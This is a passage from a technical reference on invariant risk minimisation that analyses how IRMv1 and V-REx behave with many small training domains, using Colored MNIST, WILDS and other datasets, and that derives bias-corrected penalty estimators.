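|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.7% / 50.0% | 83.1% / 45.5% | 83.0% / 54.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% / 49.5% | 82.1% / 49.3% | 81.6% / 55.0% |
| 100 | 50.2% / 49.4% | 80.5% / 49.1% | 80.9% / 48.7% |
| 500 | 49.6% / 47.0% | 79.2% / 42.6% | 81.5% / 43.1% |
| 1,000 | 49.7% / 48.7% | 79.0% / 41.9% | 80.0% / 42.2% |

IRMv1 behaves like a null predictor throughout, even with two domains. Most likely λ was too large or training got stuck. Small domains cannot be the cause, because sampling noise in the penalty is tiny when there are only two domains. The penalty wasn't too weak to reject colour either, because test accuracy would then be far below 50%. Since IRMv1 had no above-chance accuracy to lose in these runs, its flat results are no evidence about splitting.

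REx does use the image, since its training accuracy is around 80%. Its figures look like those of a model that mixes the two features. In the linear setting, test accuracy rises slightly at first and then falls by about 7 points between 100 and 500 domains. In the sine setting, it falls by about 13 points between 8 and 1,000 domains. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.2 and 2.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either fall.

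Splitting the data explains only part of REx's poor performance. A model that predicts from shape would score 75%, and REx scores 21 to 30 points below that with two domains. Going from 2 to 1,000 domains lowers its score by another 4 points in the linear setting and 12 in the sine setting.

A plausible explanation for the early rise is that splitting the data adds a little signal at first. When colour agreement drifts along a straight line, T equal groups capture 1 − 1/T² of its variance, which is 75% for two groups and 94% for four. After that the signal stops growing, while the noise continues to rise. The position of the fall also roughly fits the theory. If this version also has 50,000 images, accuracy in the linear setting drops between 500 and 100 images per domain. The calculated switch to colour comes at 55 images per domain for a large λ and at more than that for a moderate one.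 Those calculations assume two fixed levels of colour agreement, so the numbers do not carry over exactly.

### The synthetic logit data

A smaller test uses 2,000 artificial samples with a two-dimensional invariant feature and a 20-dimensional spurious one. The invariant feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while how often the spurious feature agrees with it changes over time. The table gives test accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

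| Domains | Samples per domain | IRMv1, linear | REx, linear | IRMv1, sine | REx, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 53.1 (1.9) | 39.7 (4.6) | 66.2 (4.3) | 59.8 (1.2) |
| 4 | 500 | 55.4 (6.9) | 55.8 (12.5) | 69.9 (2.4) | 64.1 (11.3) |
| 5 | 400 | 39.4 (11.7) | 50.8 (11.7) | 56.0 (3.9) | 65.2 (5.8) |
| 8 | 250 | 47.9 (2.4) | 46.5 (0.8) | 59.0 (5.3) | 68.2 (5.5) |
| 16 | 125 | 30.7 (4.5) | 44.1 (9.5) | 56.9 (5.0) | 67.8 (6.6) |
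| 50 | 40 | 27.3 (1.0) | 42.7 (11.5) | 42.7 (11.5) | 61.2 (2.8) |
| 100 | 20 | 25.9 (2.9) | 41.9 (0.5) | 41.3 (13.7) | 63.3 (5.1) |

ERM scored 25.3% on the linear data and 36.2% on the sine data. The clearest result in the table is that IRMv1's score on the linear data falls by 29 points between 4 and 100 domains, about seven times the standard error of the difference, to the same level as ERM's.

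The evidence that REx gets worse with more domains is much weaker. On the linear data, its score falls by 14 points between 4 and 100 domains, but that is slightly less than two standard errors. On the sine data, its score doesn't fall consistently, and it is still 63% with only 20 samples per domain. So very small domains did not always make REx fail, which fits the earlier result that noise does not always favour the spurious feature.

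IRMv1 ends up relying on the spurious feature here instead of performing at chance. This could happen even if the penalty had shrunk the model's outputs almost to zero, because accuracy depends only on their sign. Lin and colleagues don't report the size of the outputs, so we can't tell whether the penalty shrank them or stopped working.

Some of the figures also look like copying errors:

- The REx result for 100 domains on the linear logit data, 41.87 with a standard deviation of 0.48, is identical to the REx result for 1,000 domains on Colored MNIST.
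- The figure 42.73, with a standard deviation of 11.47, appears for both REx on the linear data and IRMv1 on the sine data.
- The main logit table gives 46.46% as the best REx result on the linear data, with eight domains, while the detailed table has 55.80% with four.
- The standard deviation of that eight-domain result is 7.50 in one table and 0.75 in the other.

An earlier preprint by Lin and colleagues contains the same repeated values, so it can't be used to find the correct ones. The fall of IRMv1 on the linear data does not depend on any of these values, but the endpoint for REx does.

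### Memorisation as a rival explanation

Lin, Dong and colleagues prove that a network that has memorised its training labels, with zero loss on every sample, solves the IRM problem and minimises the IRMv1 objective, whichever features it uses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) makes the related point that when a linear model can classify the data perfectly, the IRMv1 penalty with losses such as the logistic loss favours a large margin between the classes, which is a different property from invariance.

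Lin, Dong and colleagues trained networks with ERM and measured the invariance penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the network learned to use colour, then fell to zero as it memorised the data. At the end of training, 60% to 70% of the network's test predictions still depended on colour. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

They also trained the invariance methods on random subsets of Colored MNIST, always with two domains.

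| Training images | Images per domain | IRMv1 | REx | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

Memorisation explains this decline better than sampling noise in the penalty of a fixed model. BIRM, which was designed to resist overfitting, loses far less accuracy, and the sampling noise is too small to cause the decline. With 2,500 images per domain, the noise for the shape model is 0.000075, or 3% of the signal from colour.

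Network size has a similar effect. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the width of the hidden layers on the full 50,000 images. Increasing the width from 160 to 640 units per layer lowered IRMv1's accuracy from 68.5% to 60.2%, while ERM's rose slightly. Their sparse version, which limits how many weights the network can use during training, reached 73.6% with 640 units. A second network could recover an image's colour from the ordinary IRM network's learned features 89% of the time, but did no better than chance with the sparse network's features.

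Memorisation therefore reduces accuracy with two domains, and could also contribute to the decline in the splitting experiments. Splitting the data does not make it easier to reach zero loss in every domain, because the number of labels to memorise stays at 50,000. But a network can also fit the chance differences between domains, which are larger when the domains are small.

Training accuracies do not suggest that memorisation increases with the number of domains. When Lin, Dong and colleagues trained IRMv1 on 10,000 images without weight decay (a standard restraint on large weights), it scored 95% in training and 22% at test, a gap typical of memorisation. With very strong weight decay, it scored 50% on both, the same as a null predictor. In the splitting experiment with linear drift, the training accuracy of REx fell from 83% to 79% as the number of domains rose from 2 to 1,000, whereas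 more memorisation should have raised it.

V-REx may even discourage memorisation, because it gives negative weights to domains with unusually low risk. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that V-REx and IRM are more robust to noisy labels than ERM in synthetic experiments.

The remedies for memorisation also performed poorly in small domains. BIRM scored 66.4% with 10,000 images in two domains, but 47.2% with 50,000 images in 1,024 domains. The sparse method scored 52.2% with 1,024 domains. The comparison is weaker because Lin and colleagues did not publish the settings they used for both. BIRM also fits a distribution over classifiers in each domain, which is hard to do with 49 images.

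The best evidence on this point comes from an extra experiment by Lin and colleagues on the drifting Colored MNIST data. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network, which left little capacity for memorising. On the linear data, ERM scored 84.8% in training and 10.6% at test, almost exactly what a classifier using only colour would score on the original dataset. The table's few-domains column shows the best result among groupings into 2, 4, 8 and 16 domains.

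| Method and drift | Few domains, test accuracy | 1,000 domains, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, linear | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| IRMv1, sine | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| REx, linear | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| REx, sine | 62.2% | 46.1% |

Accuracy is lower with 1,000 domains in three of the four comparisons, and by 16 points for REx on the sine data, so small domains can reduce accuracy even without memorisation. On the linear data, however, REx is more accurate with 1,000 domains. The size of the harm is also imprecise, because the column for few domains reports the best of four groupings, which inflates its accuracy.

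Fixing the features also raised IRMv1's training accuracy to between 76% and 77%, from about 50% when it trained the whole network. On these data, the penalty therefore does not always cause the collapse to chance seen in the earlier runs.

### Penalty weights and training schedules

Lin and colleagues list the penalty weight they used for CIL on every dataset, including 8,000 on Colored MNIST, but list none for the methods they compare it with. If those methods kept the same penalty weight at every split, some of the decline may come from using a weight that suits two large domains but is far too high for 1,024 small ones.

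The thresholds calculated earlier for the logarithmic loss show how much this could matter. For V-REx to favour the shape model over both the colour model and the null predictor, λ has to be between about 19 and 14,000 with two domains, but between about 13 and 28 with 1,024. The ratio of the highest workable value to the lowest therefore falls from more than 700 to about two. At λ = 10,000, V-REx already favours the null predictor with four domains.

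Standard recipes use penalty weights of about that size. Ahuja and colleagues trained with a small penalty weight for 190 steps, then raised it to a value of at least 10,000, which they chose with validation data from the training domains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that REx handles input shifts better than IRM only with appropriate settings, and describes a random search over 340 combinations of settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, the settings in the original IRM experiment came from a random search that picked the network that performed best on the test set.

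A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each number of domains, without using the test domain. A low training penalty is a poor criterion for choosing λ. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, several methods reached similar IRMv1 penalties on the training domains of Colored MNIST over the last 50 epochs, but their test results differed markedly.

It is also unclear which formula for REx the experiments used. The preprint by Lin and colleagues adds λ times the variance to the sum of the risks, while the published version also multiplies the variance by the number of domains. If the code followed the preprint, the effective penalty weight would be 512 times smaller with 1,024 domains than with two, and REx would behave more like ERM. The accuracies don't fit this explanation well, because ERM's training accuracy on the linear Colored MNIST data was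 86%, and REx's moved away from that figure as the number of domains grew.

### Other evidence on splitting and adding domains

Splitting one domain's data to create new domains also worsened the estimates from a different kind of method. *Identifying Invariant Factors Across Multiple Environments with KL Regression* (2020) studies linear relationships that hidden variables distort in each domain. Its method fits a model to each domain's covariance matrix. The researchers attribute the worse estimates to the fact that the new domains added no diversity.

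Their variance formula does not predict this extra error. Splitting every domain into two halves with identical covariances doubles the number of domains and halves the samples in each, and these two changes cancel exactly in the formula. But the formula treats the noise level in each domain as known and the measured covariances as given. The extra error probably comes from estimating these quantities from fewer samples, much as the extra V-REx penalty comes from estimating risks.

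Adding new domains can instead improve performance. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) varied the number of domains from 2 to 10 in simple problems with five spurious dimensions. These domains had different distributions, unlike the random pieces of Colored MNIST. On one problem, IGA improved greatly as the number of domains grew, but it did not improve when the researchers scrambled the same features together.

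No independent replication of the experiment with 1,024 domains is known from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is the 2026 study of rotated Colored MNIST described earlier. It kept the total amount of data fixed, but it used at most 17 domains and changed their diversity along with their size.

The existing experiments also don't test the form of the threshold, because Lin and colleagues kept the total at 50,000 images while they varied the number of domains. Repeating the sweep with 12,500 images would help test it. If failure begins at a fixed number of samples per domain, it should begin with a quarter as many domains as before. If it begins when the number of domains reaches some multiple of √n, as their proposition states, it should begin with half as many. Memorisation would have to stay constant between the two sweeps, and using a linear layer on fixed features would make that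 easier.

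## Results on real datasets with many small domains

Results on real datasets are harder to interpret than those on Colored MNIST because nobody knows how accurately the invariant features predict the label. They can still show whether smaller domains reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested this on three real datasets and found that the answer depended on both the dataset and the method.

### Server load, insurance fraud and house prices

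Each Alipay server record has ten features, such as network traffic, and the model predicts whether processor use exceeds 13%. Lin and colleagues tested on the records from 10:00 to 15:00, when the workload varies most, and trained on the other 19 hours. The training data can be split into 19 hourly domains of 1,800 records each or 1,140 one-minute domains of 30 records each. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

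| Method | Hourly domains | One-minute domains |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.5% (0.1) | 66.2% (0.1) |
| REx | 65.9% (0.4) | 64.0% (0.9) |
| ERM, which ignores domains | 57.4% (0.6) | 57.4% (0.6) |

Grouping by minute multiplies the sampling noise in a plug-in penalty by 60, yet IRMv1 drops by only 0.3 points and REx by 1.9. Both methods still beat ERM by more than 6 points. Both declines are too large to come from differences between training runs, but every run used the same five-hour test period, so the declines might not recur on another day.

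The harm is smaller than expected from the earlier estimate, which put the noise for one-minute domains at 7.5 times the signal. Perhaps the competing models have similar loss variances, in which case most of the noise cancels. One-minute domains may also capture real changes that hourly averages hide. Or the program may have computed the penalties on small batches, which would make the noise at each step similar for both groupings. Lin and colleagues don't give the batch size.

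The paper doesn't report how many records exceed the threshold, so a predictor that always gives the more common answer could score close to 66%. This makes the gain over ERM weaker evidence of invariance than it looks.

For the other two datasets, Lin and colleagues varied the number of domains from 2 to 50. The insurance model uses 13 features to predict whether a vehicle claim is fraudulent. Its domains are age groups, with customers aged 19 to 49 used for training and those aged 50 to 64 for testing. The housing model uses 17 features to predict whether a house costs more than the average for its year. Its domains are periods of construction, with 1900 to 1950 used for training and 1950 to 2000 for testing.

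| Domains | IRMv1, insurance | REx, insurance | IRMv1, houses | REx, houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.5% (1.4) | 74.4% (1.3) | 72.7% (3.6) | 71.0% (0.1) |
| 5 | 68.4% (1.1) | 74.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (1.4) | 71.3% (1.2) |
| 10 | 67.3% (1.6) | 73.2% (1.7) | 73.0% (1.9) | 70.5% (0.3) |
| 25 | 54.3% (1.8) | 73.0% (0.2) | 74.4% (2.1) | 71.0% (1.3) |
| 50 | 52.1% (2.1) | 72.9% (0.5) | 75.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (0.9) |

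ERM scored 72.8% on insurance and 73.9% on houses.

The clearest decline is IRMv1's on insurance, where it loses 19 points, 13 of them between 10 and 25 domains. Its training accuracy also falls, from 75% with coarse age groups to 55% with the finest. A model that had switched to a spurious feature would still do well in training, so the decline looks more like a collapse towards the null predictor. REx loses only 1.5 points on the same data, slightly less than two standard errors, and its training accuracy stays near 78%.

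On houses, IRMv1's score rises by 2.7 points, only slightly more than one standard error. REx's score falls by about 2 points, almost entirely between 25 and 50 domains. REx scores below ERM even with two domains, so small domains can't be the main reason for its poor result.

Splitting real data therefore has a severe effect on IRMv1 with the insurance data, a small effect on REx with the server records and no detectable effect on IRMv1 with the housing data. The predicted thresholds can't be checked against these results, because Lin and colleagues give no sample sizes for the insurance and housing data. The split of the insurance data into 50 groups is also odd. If the ages are whole years, the training data contain at most 31 different ages, so 50 groups would have to separate people of the same age or leave some groups empty. However, IRMv1 already collapses with 25 groups.

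### The WILDS benchmark

The WILDS tasks include far more domains. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with IRM, CORAL and group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst training domain. All scores in the table are for new domains, and higher is better. These are the benchmark's original baselines, so they don't include later methods.

| Task | Training domains | Average samples per domain | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
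|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 44,930 scaffolds | 7.8 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Python files | 5,477 repositories | 15 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,252 reviewers | 196 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Wildlife photos | 243 cameras | 534 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| Cell images | 33 experiments | 1,231 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| Tissue images | 5 hospitals, including test | about 91,000 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 68.4 |

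The score for molecules is average precision, which is high when the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. The score for wildlife photos is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms and gives every species equal weight. The other scores are accuracies.

The Amazon task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and the score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. Koh and colleagues took this measure from federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The task therefore resembles a federated problem with each reviewer as a small domain, except that all the reviews are available in one place during training.

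Only CORAL on wildlife photos beats ERM. But the shortfalls elsewhere don't consistently grow as domains get smaller. IRM scores almost three quarters lower than ERM on cell images, which have about 1,200 images per experiment, but only 1.4 points lower on reviews, which have about 200 reviews per reviewer.

Koh and colleagues computed the penalties on small batches, by default with 8 samples from each selected domain, so a plug-in penalty would have noise of σ²/8 however large the domains are. Domain size may therefore be the wrong quantity to compare, and the WILDS results give little evidence of how it affects the noise.

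In the molecule dataset, where each scaffold is a domain, many domains have fewer than 8 samples. IRM and CORAL reached 15.9% and 20.0% average precision on the training data, compared with 36.1% for ERM. Koh and colleagues conclude that both methods underfit the training data, and note that both were designed for larger domains.

IRM has the same problem on wildlife photos. On new photos from the training cameras, it scored 22.4, compared with 47.0 for ERM. Koh and colleagues suspect that the penalty estimate may be too low when the program draws samples without replacement from a small domain.

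A plug-in penalty would be too high, not too low, so the program presumably multiplied the average slopes of two separate groups of photos. If one group of a camera's N photos happens to have above-average slopes, the other group must have below-average slopes, which makes the product too small. The product's expected shortfall from the squared average slope of all N photos is S²/N, where S² is the variance of those photos' slopes.

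This can distort training because, once the network has brought a camera's average slope close to zero, the expected penalty is negative, and the network can lower it further by making the slopes more variable. Koh and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, small domains harmed IRM on this task through a different mechanism from the upward bias of a plug-in penalty.

### Differences in weighting and tuning

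IRM and CORAL also differ from ERM in how they sample the data, in addition to the penalty. For IRM and CORAL, the program selects every domain equally often, so samples from small domains count for more in the average loss. The cameras have between 1 and 8,494 photos each, with a median of 194. A photo from a camera with 10 photos therefore has 100 times the weight of one from a camera with 1,000.

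Sampling a minority domain more often can have a large effect on its own. In the WILDS task of detecting toxic comments, IRM scored 66.3% and CORAL 65.6% on the worst demographic group, compared with 56.0% for ERM. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to the extra sampling of the minority domain rather than to their invariance penalties.

The tuning favoured ERM. Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM, reused them for the other methods, and then searched only over the penalty weight. For IRM they tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On the molecule, Python file and review datasets, the best weight was 1, the lowest they tried. A smaller weight might have brought IRM closer to ERM, so the limited search may explain part of the gap.

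### Why these scores cannot identify the cause

Invariance methods can fail to beat ERM even when domains are few and large, as on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. The same happened when Wong and colleagues tested IRM and V-REx on five other image datasets from DomainBed, which tends to have fewer domains per dataset than WILDS. All methods started from the same pretrained features. On four of the datasets, accuracy averaged 69.2% for ERM, 69.5% for IRM and 69.6% for V-REx. On the fifth, DomainNet, ERM scored 33.5%, IRM 22.7% and V-REx 26.6%.

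Such results may occur because a benchmark has no strong spurious feature. An invariance penalty can help only if ERM relies on a feature that stops being predictive in new domains. On Amazon reviews, ERM's average accuracy is 74.7% for reviewers in the training data and 71.9% for new ones, which leaves little room for an invariance method to improve. On the Alipay data, by contrast, ERM's accuracy falls from 90% in training to 57% at test.

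Even a large drop isn't necessarily caused by a spurious feature. New code repositories use functions that the model has rarely or never seen, and new scaffolds have unfamiliar structures. Removing a spurious feature doesn't teach the model about these functions or structures.

The true risks may also differ between domains even for a model that uses only invariant features. This happens when some cases are harder than others and the domains contain them in different proportions. In an example from Wong and colleagues, hospitals may have different shares of smokers while the relation between smoking and lung cancer diagnosis stays the same.

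Suppose the best possible model makes errors on 5% of non-smokers and 25% of smokers. Its error rate is then 9% in a hospital where 20% of patients smoke and 17% in one where 60% smoke. The variance of these two risks is 0.0016, about two thirds of the variance that comes from using colour in Colored MNIST. V-REx would penalise this model, although it uses no spurious feature.

Wong and colleagues measured the effect on their version of Colored MNIST with uneven label noise. The table gives test accuracy over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

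| Method | Same mixture of digits in every domain | Different mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% (2.3) | 51.1% (0.9) |
| IRM | 67.2% (2.7) | 61.3% (4.7) |
| V-REx | 67.4% (2.3) | 58.2% (2.3) |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% (2.9) | 74.7% (3.8) |

V-REx loses 9 points, nearly three standard errors, when the mixtures differ. IRM's decline is too uncertain to count as evidence. Wong and colleagues propose weighted risk invariance, which avoids the problem by comparing domains on similar cases. For each pair of domains, it weights a sample's loss in one domain by how common that sample's invariant features are in the other. An invariant model then has equal weighted risks in both.

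This correction would be hard to apply to thousands of small domains because it estimates the feature distribution in each domain and compares every pair of domains. With 1,252 reviewers, there are 783,126 pairs, and each estimate would have to come from about 200 reviews.

The WILDS data probably contain true risk differences of this kind. Some cameras mostly take photos with no animals, while others photograph many rare species. Each cell experiment uses a single cell type, and models do better on the most common type than on the rarest. Koh and colleagues suggest that some reviewers write text that reveals little about their star rating.

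The reviewer figures allow a rough estimate of how much true accuracy varies between reviewers. If every reviewer had the same true accuracy of 71.9%, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65.4% with 75 test reviews each, but the observed value is 53.8%. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed across reviewers, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. That makes τ² about 0.017 and σ² about 0.185, so the break-even point is only 11 reviews per reviewer.

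A V-REx penalty on complete training domains of 196 reviews would therefore have noise of only about 5% of τ². But Koh and colleagues used batches of 8 reviews, so the noise would be about 1.4 times τ² even if all 8 came from one reviewer. Some reviewers' ratings are simply harder to predict, which also increases τ², so a large τ² doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on a spurious feature. V-REx would push the model to equalise accuracy across reviewers in either case.

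Differences in true risk also make the splitting results harder to interpret. Unlike a random split, grouping server records by minute instead of by hour may make inputs vary more between domains, so an invariant model's true risks may differ more. REx's 1.9-point decline on those records could come from these larger differences or from having fewer samples in each domain.

### Holding the number of domains fixed

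A better experiment would remove samples within each domain but keep all the domains. The Amazon data suit this experiment because each of the 1,252 training reviewers has at least 75 reviews. A researcher could train with 75 randomly chosen reviews per reviewer, then with 38, then with 19. Each reduction would double the noise in a plug-in penalty without changing the true risks of any given model.

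The program would have to compute the penalty on complete domains, or at least on a fixed share of each. If it always used 8 reviews per reviewer, removing reviews would leave the noise at each step unchanged, and any decline would have another cause, such as memorisation. The researcher should also retune λ for each domain size.

Removing reviews reduces the total amount of data as well, which hurts every method, including ERM. Two of the runs should therefore have the same total:

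| Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,252 | 19 | 23,788 |
| 317 | 75 | 23,775 |

ERM should do about equally well in both settings, or slightly better with more reviewers. More reviewers should also help an invariance method by giving it more differences to learn from. If the method still falls further behind ERM with 19 reviews per reviewer, noise is the likely cause. If the gap is the same for all domain sizes, true risk differences or the lack of a spurious feature explain it better.

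Shuffling the reviewer labels would test whether sampling noise alone can make the penalty harmful. The shuffled domains keep their sizes but all follow the same distribution, so any differences the penalty responds to are sampling noise. If the penalty still lowers accuracy relative to ERM with the same sample weighting, the cause must be either this noise or problems in the optimisation.

*Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the first part of this design. The researchers train models on one domain at a time and keep a small store of samples from earlier domains. Versions of V-REx, CORAL and three other invariance methods compare the current domain with the stored samples. The researchers cut the store from its original 1,000 or 5,000 samples to 50% and then 25% of that size, while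 keeping the sequence of domains the same.

With fewer samples from each earlier domain, the invariance methods still beat strong competitors that also store samples, by about 4 points on average across six datasets. But Janetzky and colleagues also added a term that keeps each domain's statistics close to their earlier values, partly because small stores make the estimates noisy, and they kept all the data from the current domain. The result shows that invariance methods can tolerate some loss of samples with this extra term, but it doesn't test a plain penalty on thousands of small domains.

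## Removing the sampling noise from the penalty

On average, the V-REx penalty exceeds τ² by σ²/m. If each domain has at least two samples, a researcher can estimate σ² from the losses used in the penalty and subtract the excess. There are three ways to do this, all correct on average for a fixed model, but they differ in precision.

### Three corrected penalties

The most direct way is subtraction. If ℓₜᵢ is the loss on sample i in domain t, the estimated loss variance in that domain is

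σ̂ₜ² = Σᵢ (ℓₜᵢ − R̂ₜ)² / (m − 1),

and the corrected penalty is

**(sample variance of the empirical risks) − (1/T) Σₜ σ̂ₜ²/m.**

The corrected penalty has expected value τ², provided that σ² is estimated with a divisor of m − 1. With two samples per domain, dividing by m instead would halve the estimate of σ² and leave half of the noise in the penalty.

The second way uses pairs of samples. Let c be the average risk over all domains. Take two different samples from the same domain, subtract c from each loss, and multiply the results. The two errors are independent, so the expected product is (Rₜ − c)². For the shape model in Colored MNIST, with the error rate as the loss and c = 0.25, a pair has three possible outcomes:

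| Outcome | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1/16 | 0.5625 |
| One wrong | 6/16 | −0.1875 |
| Both right | 9/16 | 0.0625 |

The average product is exactly zero, as it should be for an invariant model. The same calculation for the colour model gives 0.0025.

Squaring R̂ₜ − c multiplies each centred loss by itself and by the others, and the products of a loss with itself cause the bias. Averaging the products over all pairs of different samples in a domain leaves these out, and gives the same number as subtraction if c is known. In practice c is the measured average, which lowers the result by σ²/n, or less than 0.000004 for the shape model with 50,000 images.

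The third way splits each domain into two random halves. For IRMv1, the program computes the slope of the risk on each half and multiplies the two slopes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* shows that the V-REx penalty is proportional to the average squared difference between the risks of two domains. The program replaces each squared difference with (Aₛ − Aₜ)(Bₛ − Bₜ), where Aₜ and Bₜ are the average losses on the two halves of domain t.

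For an invariant model, the all-pairs estimate has a standard error of about

σ² · √(2 / (n(m − 1))).

Splitting the samples into halves ignores pairs within the same half, which makes the standard error up to 1.4 times as large. A version that takes less computation puts each sample in only one pair, and its standard error is σ²√(2/n) for any domain size. The table shows the standard errors for the shape model with 50,000 images.

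| Domains | Samples per domain | All pairs | Two halves | Each sample in one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 0.0012 |
| 1,024 | about 49 | 0.00017 | 0.00024 | 0.0012 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.00040 | 0.00053 | 0.0012 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

Ahuja and colleagues use the version in the last column for IRMv1, pairing the first sample in a domain with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. They chose it because it makes the penalty an average of independent products, which let them apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. There are n/2 products regardless of the number of domains. The all-pairs estimate is about seven times as precise at 49 samples per domain, but its products share samples, so the proof would need a different inequality.

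### Which programs correct the bias

Arjovsky and colleagues gave a correction for IRMv1 in the original paper. They multiply gradients from two random batches of the same domain and describe the result as an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient. The program in their appendix shuffles each domain, averages the losses in even and odd positions separately, and multiplies the gradients of the two averages. Because the program reshuffles at every step, the average of this product over many steps approaches the all-pairs value.

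The two batches must not share any samples. If a program draws them independently from a domain of 49 images, some images appear in both, and the expected product is the squared average slope of all 49, which is the plug-in penalty again.

The code for the experiments seems to differ from the appendix. Creager and colleagues published a modified copy of the IRM code on GitHub, with a link to the official repository. In the version on uithub, a site that displays code repositories as text, the Colored MNIST program computes one slope for the whole domain and squares it. The program for the synthetic data does the same with a gradient. If Creager and colleagues left these lines unchanged, the published IRM results came from plug-in penalties.

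With two domains of 25,000 images, the plug-in noise for the shape model is 0.000009. But the script for Colored MNIST sets λ to about 191,000, so the noise adds 1.7 to the objective, three times the model's average loss. Correcting the penalty would not help much here, because with two domains the standard error is as large as the bias. In general, with T domains the bias is about √(T/2) times the standard error, or 22 times with 1,024 domains, so the correction is most useful when there are many domains.

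Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM*, a documentation page for the domain-generalisation package DomainLab, recommends splitting each batch in two to get an unbiased IRM penalty. GOOD, a library for distribution shift in graph data, computes the V-REx penalty as the variance of the domains' average losses, with no correction for sampling noise. It skips domains that are missing from the batch and sets the penalty to zero if only one is present. Xie and colleagues likewise define V-REx with the sample variance of the empirical risks. Both use the plug-in form, though other V-REx code may differ.

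### Shape and colour after the correction

The following figures are this reference's own calculations, not published results. They use the error rate as the loss, all pairs, and 50,000 images split at random, half from each original domain. The corrected columns show the expected value and the standard error.

| Domains | Shape, plug-in | Colour, plug-in | Shape, corrected | Colour, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
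| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 | 0 ± 0.00005 | 0.0025 ± 0.00016 |
| 1,024 | 0.0038 | 0.0051 | 0 ± 0.00017 | 0.0025 ± 0.00020 |
| 5,000 | 0.0188 | 0.0150 | 0 ± 0.00040 | 0.0025 ± 0.00032 |
| 25,000 | 0.0938 | 0.0650 | 0 ± 0.0012 | 0.0025 ± 0.00084 |

With 25,000 domains of two images each, the plug-in penalty ranks the two models incorrectly in practically every dataset, while the corrected penalty ranks them correctly in about 96% of datasets. So for fixed models, the data often still contain enough information to rank them correctly when the plug-in penalty fails.

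The correction also improves the choice of model well before that point. With 1,024 domains and λ = 100, the plug-in objective was lower for the colour model in roughly one dataset in five. The corrected objectives average 0.25 for shape and 0.40 for colour. The standard deviation of their difference is still about 0.026, so the colour model would almost never have the lower corrected objective.

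Each domain needs about three images for the shape model's standard error to be a third of the signal. With the plug-in penalty, each domain needs 75 images just for the noise to equal the signal. Adding domains of the same size also helps now, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of domains, but it would not reduce the plug-in bias.

Harder comparisons need more data. The between-domain variance is 0.000625 for the rule that predicts the second class only when shape and colour both indicate it. With 1,024 domains, the difference between this rule's corrected penalty and the shape model's is about three standard errors. With 25,000 domains, the difference is half a standard error, and the corrected penalties rank the two models in the wrong order in about a third of datasets.

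The one-minute domains of the Alipay server records are a more realistic case. With the earlier assumptions of σ² = 0.09 and τ² = 0.0004, the plug-in noise is 0.003, while the corrected penalty of an invariant model has a standard error of about 0.00011. Grouping by minute could then work if the records within a minute are independent.

### Negative penalties

When the true penalty is zero, an unbiased estimate of it falls below zero about half of the time, and the objective then rewards the model for making the penalty more negative. For a model that uses only shape and outputs log-odds of ±a, the corrected V-REx penalty under the logarithmic loss is a² times the corrected variance of the model's error rates. With 1,024 domains and λ = 100, an estimate one standard error above zero lowers the model's best confidence from 75% to 72%, while an estimate one standard error below zero raises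 it to 80%. Both are much closer to 75% than the 56% under the plug-in penalty.

A negative penalty estimate is more harmful when the penalty weight λ is larger. If the estimate is one standard error below zero and λ is above about 200, making predictions more confident always lowers the objective, so training never converges.

Setting a negative penalty to zero prevents this. The program should average over domains first, because replacing negative values domain by domain would leave about half of the plug-in noise. The same rule applies to the standard-deviation penalty of Xie and colleagues, because a negative number has no real square root. For the shape model with 1,024 domains, replacing a negative average with zero adds back a bias of about 0.00007, compared with 0.0038 for the plug-in penalty.

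### Networks that fit their training samples

The correction is unbiased only for a model chosen without looking at the samples. A flexible network can exploit it by fitting them. Suppose a network gives half of the samples in every domain a loss of zero and the other half a loss of 2c. Every domain then has an empirical risk of c, so the variance between domains is zero. But the losses within each domain vary widely, and the subtraction makes the corrected penalty negative. The objective becomes

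c − λc²/(m − 1),

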